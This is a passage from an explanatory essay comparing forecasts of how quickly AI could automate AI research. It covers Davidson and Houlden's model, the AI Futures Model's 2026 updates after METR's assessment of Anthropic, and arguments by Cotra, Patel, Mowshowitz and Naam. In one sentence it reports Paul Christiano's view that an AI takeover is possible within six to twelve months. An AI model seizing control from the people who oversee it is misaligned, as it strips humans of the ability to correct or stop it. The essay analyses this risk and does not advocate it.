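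The model can also overstate the jump at full automation. If AI already makes software progress ten times as fast shortly before that point, reaching 30 times adds only a factor of three, and fewer easy discoveries remain. Davidson and Houlden therefore also modeled AI's help building up over five years, which raised the probability of fitting ten years of progress into one from 17% to 32%. But because this simulation starts earlier, they also used a higher r and assumed more room for improvement, so the increase doesn't show that gradual automation itself makes such rapid progress more likely.

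AI 2027's scenario is near the fast end of these results. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that it fits ten years of progress into 13 months, and their model gives about a 20% chance of progress at least that fast. At the slow end, they cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion could improve algorithms more than tenfold. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so if Erdil and Barnett are right, software alone could bring a later milestone forward by no more than about a year. The forecasters disagree mostly about how soon software research will run into diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power.

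### The AI Futures Model in 2026

The AI Futures Project has since developed the AI Futures Model, which simulates how automating coding and research changes the pace of progress. Its forecasts moved earlier during 2026, but not always because of this feedback.

In April, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the change, all concerning the trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every four months rather than every 5.5, which brings the date forward by 15 months for every ten doublings still to come. He also reduced the time horizon that an automated coder would need, at a success rate of 80%, from three years to one.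 That removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. So by August they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no speedup, so they subtract 1 and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. Going from an uplift of 2 to 3 therefore counts as one doubling. The new method made their dates only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

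Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic changed their forecasts much more. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date | What the date depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste, or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 | The current pace continues without further acceleration |
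| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 | Staff judge their uplift accurately and it keeps growing exponentially |
| Extend the rise in automation of Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 | The remaining tasks are no harder to automate |
| Extend the uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more than the last |
| Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 | Better software alone can sustain the acceleration |
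| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's findings | February 2027 (median) | The multiple of 1.7 is correct, and so is the model |

The two dates for uplift per ECI point depend on how much AI was helping a year ago. If staff reports are accurate, it was helping noticeably, and the date is December. If it was not helping much, all of the speedup has happened since, so uplift is rising more steeply and the date is July.

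The simple extrapolations are more informative than they may appear, because at least three of them leave out any further speedup from automation. Even a forecaster who rejects an intelligence explosion could get a date in 2027 by extending the recent pace. But these methods rely heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. They also extend different quantities. Staff reports give the latest date, even though people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, because the forecasters assume that the uplift grows only exponentially.

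To get the February date, Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model and kept only the simulations in which AI multiplied the pace by 1.7 in November 2026. In these simulations, AI tends to be further along than the simple extrapolation assumes. In the middle case, its skill at choosing experiments already matches that of a median researcher, and further automation then speeds up progress. When they also required a multiple of 1.2 in May, the predicted date became later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than in most of the simulations they had kept.

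This method has a serious weakness because the simulations that match are an unusual group. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a multiple of 1.7 or more by November. The matching simulations may contain extreme assumptions that happen to produce the right number for one month. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

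Filtering also treats the multiple of 1.7 as certain. Suppose METR's evidence was five times as likely if the true multiple was at least 1.7 than if it was lower. Someone who trusted the old model would then raise the probability of a multiple that high from 4% to only about 17%. A forecaster can reasonably raise it further by deciding that the old model was too cautious, but then has less reason to trust that model's date for the next milestone.

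The forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, rather than in February specifically, if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% probability that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI would be much closer to a superintelligence than a superhuman AI researcher is, and reaching it so soon requires the feedback to keep strengthening after research is automated.

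### Forecasts after METR's assessment

Cotra argues from the same evidence that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra thinks it is reasonable to assume by default that better AI will keep speeding up researchers, but a doubled pace by itself does not show that the speedup will continue.

The example with six trend-years shows roughly how much compounding such a date requires. Starting from a multiple of 1.7, developers finish the six trend-years in one year if the multiple doubles with about every 1.2 trend-years of progress. If it doubles every two trend-years, they need 1.5 years, and if it doubles every four, they need 2.2 years. Without compounding, they need 3.5 years. All four cases look almost the same at the start, so we can't tell them apart using METR's estimate of the current pace.

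Patel (2026) previously expected superintelligence to take "at least the better part of a decade", but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* now expects it by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Patel cites METR's findings but relies mainly on a comparison between AI research and mathematics, where AI has improved very quickly.

Patel agrees with Ord that there is little evidence AI can ask profound new questions, but thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, whereas an AI company mostly wants methods that work. AI could find many of these by persistently trying combinations of known ideas. Patel gives the example of the transformer, whose main ingredients existed before 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier.

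This is a good argument that AI doesn't need deep originality to speed up research. It is less convincing about Patel's date, because recognizing in hindsight that the pieces were available is much easier than picking the right combination from thousands and paying to test it at scale. Models still did poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method. Patel's date depends on that weakness disappearing within a few years, as similar weaknesses did in mathematics.

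In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks some people have moved their forecasts too far. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also argues that anyone who had taken the companies' earlier statements seriously should have changed their forecast months before METR's report. On this view, part of the sudden shift in dates comes from forecasters catching up with old evidence, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate that shift as a trend.

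These forecasts also concern different events. A superhuman AI researcher might still be poor at medicine or management, while Patel's superintelligence matches the best human experts in every field. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, a prediction about control as well as ability. A forecaster who expects AI to automate research in 2027 and one who expects superintelligence in 2030 may agree about the next three years.

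People who think the feedback is weak get much smaller changes. Naam's estimate of the loop's strength implies that, in the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast with AI's contribution as it would from outside inputs alone. If overall progress sped up by the same factor, six trend-years would take 4.8 to 5.5 years. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a stronger loop, which makes long-run growth 2.5 times as fast and would shorten six trend-years to 2.4 years. The estimates differ mainly because the two sides disagree about how much useful research AI adds today. Neither estimate allows for the loop getting stronger as AI improves.
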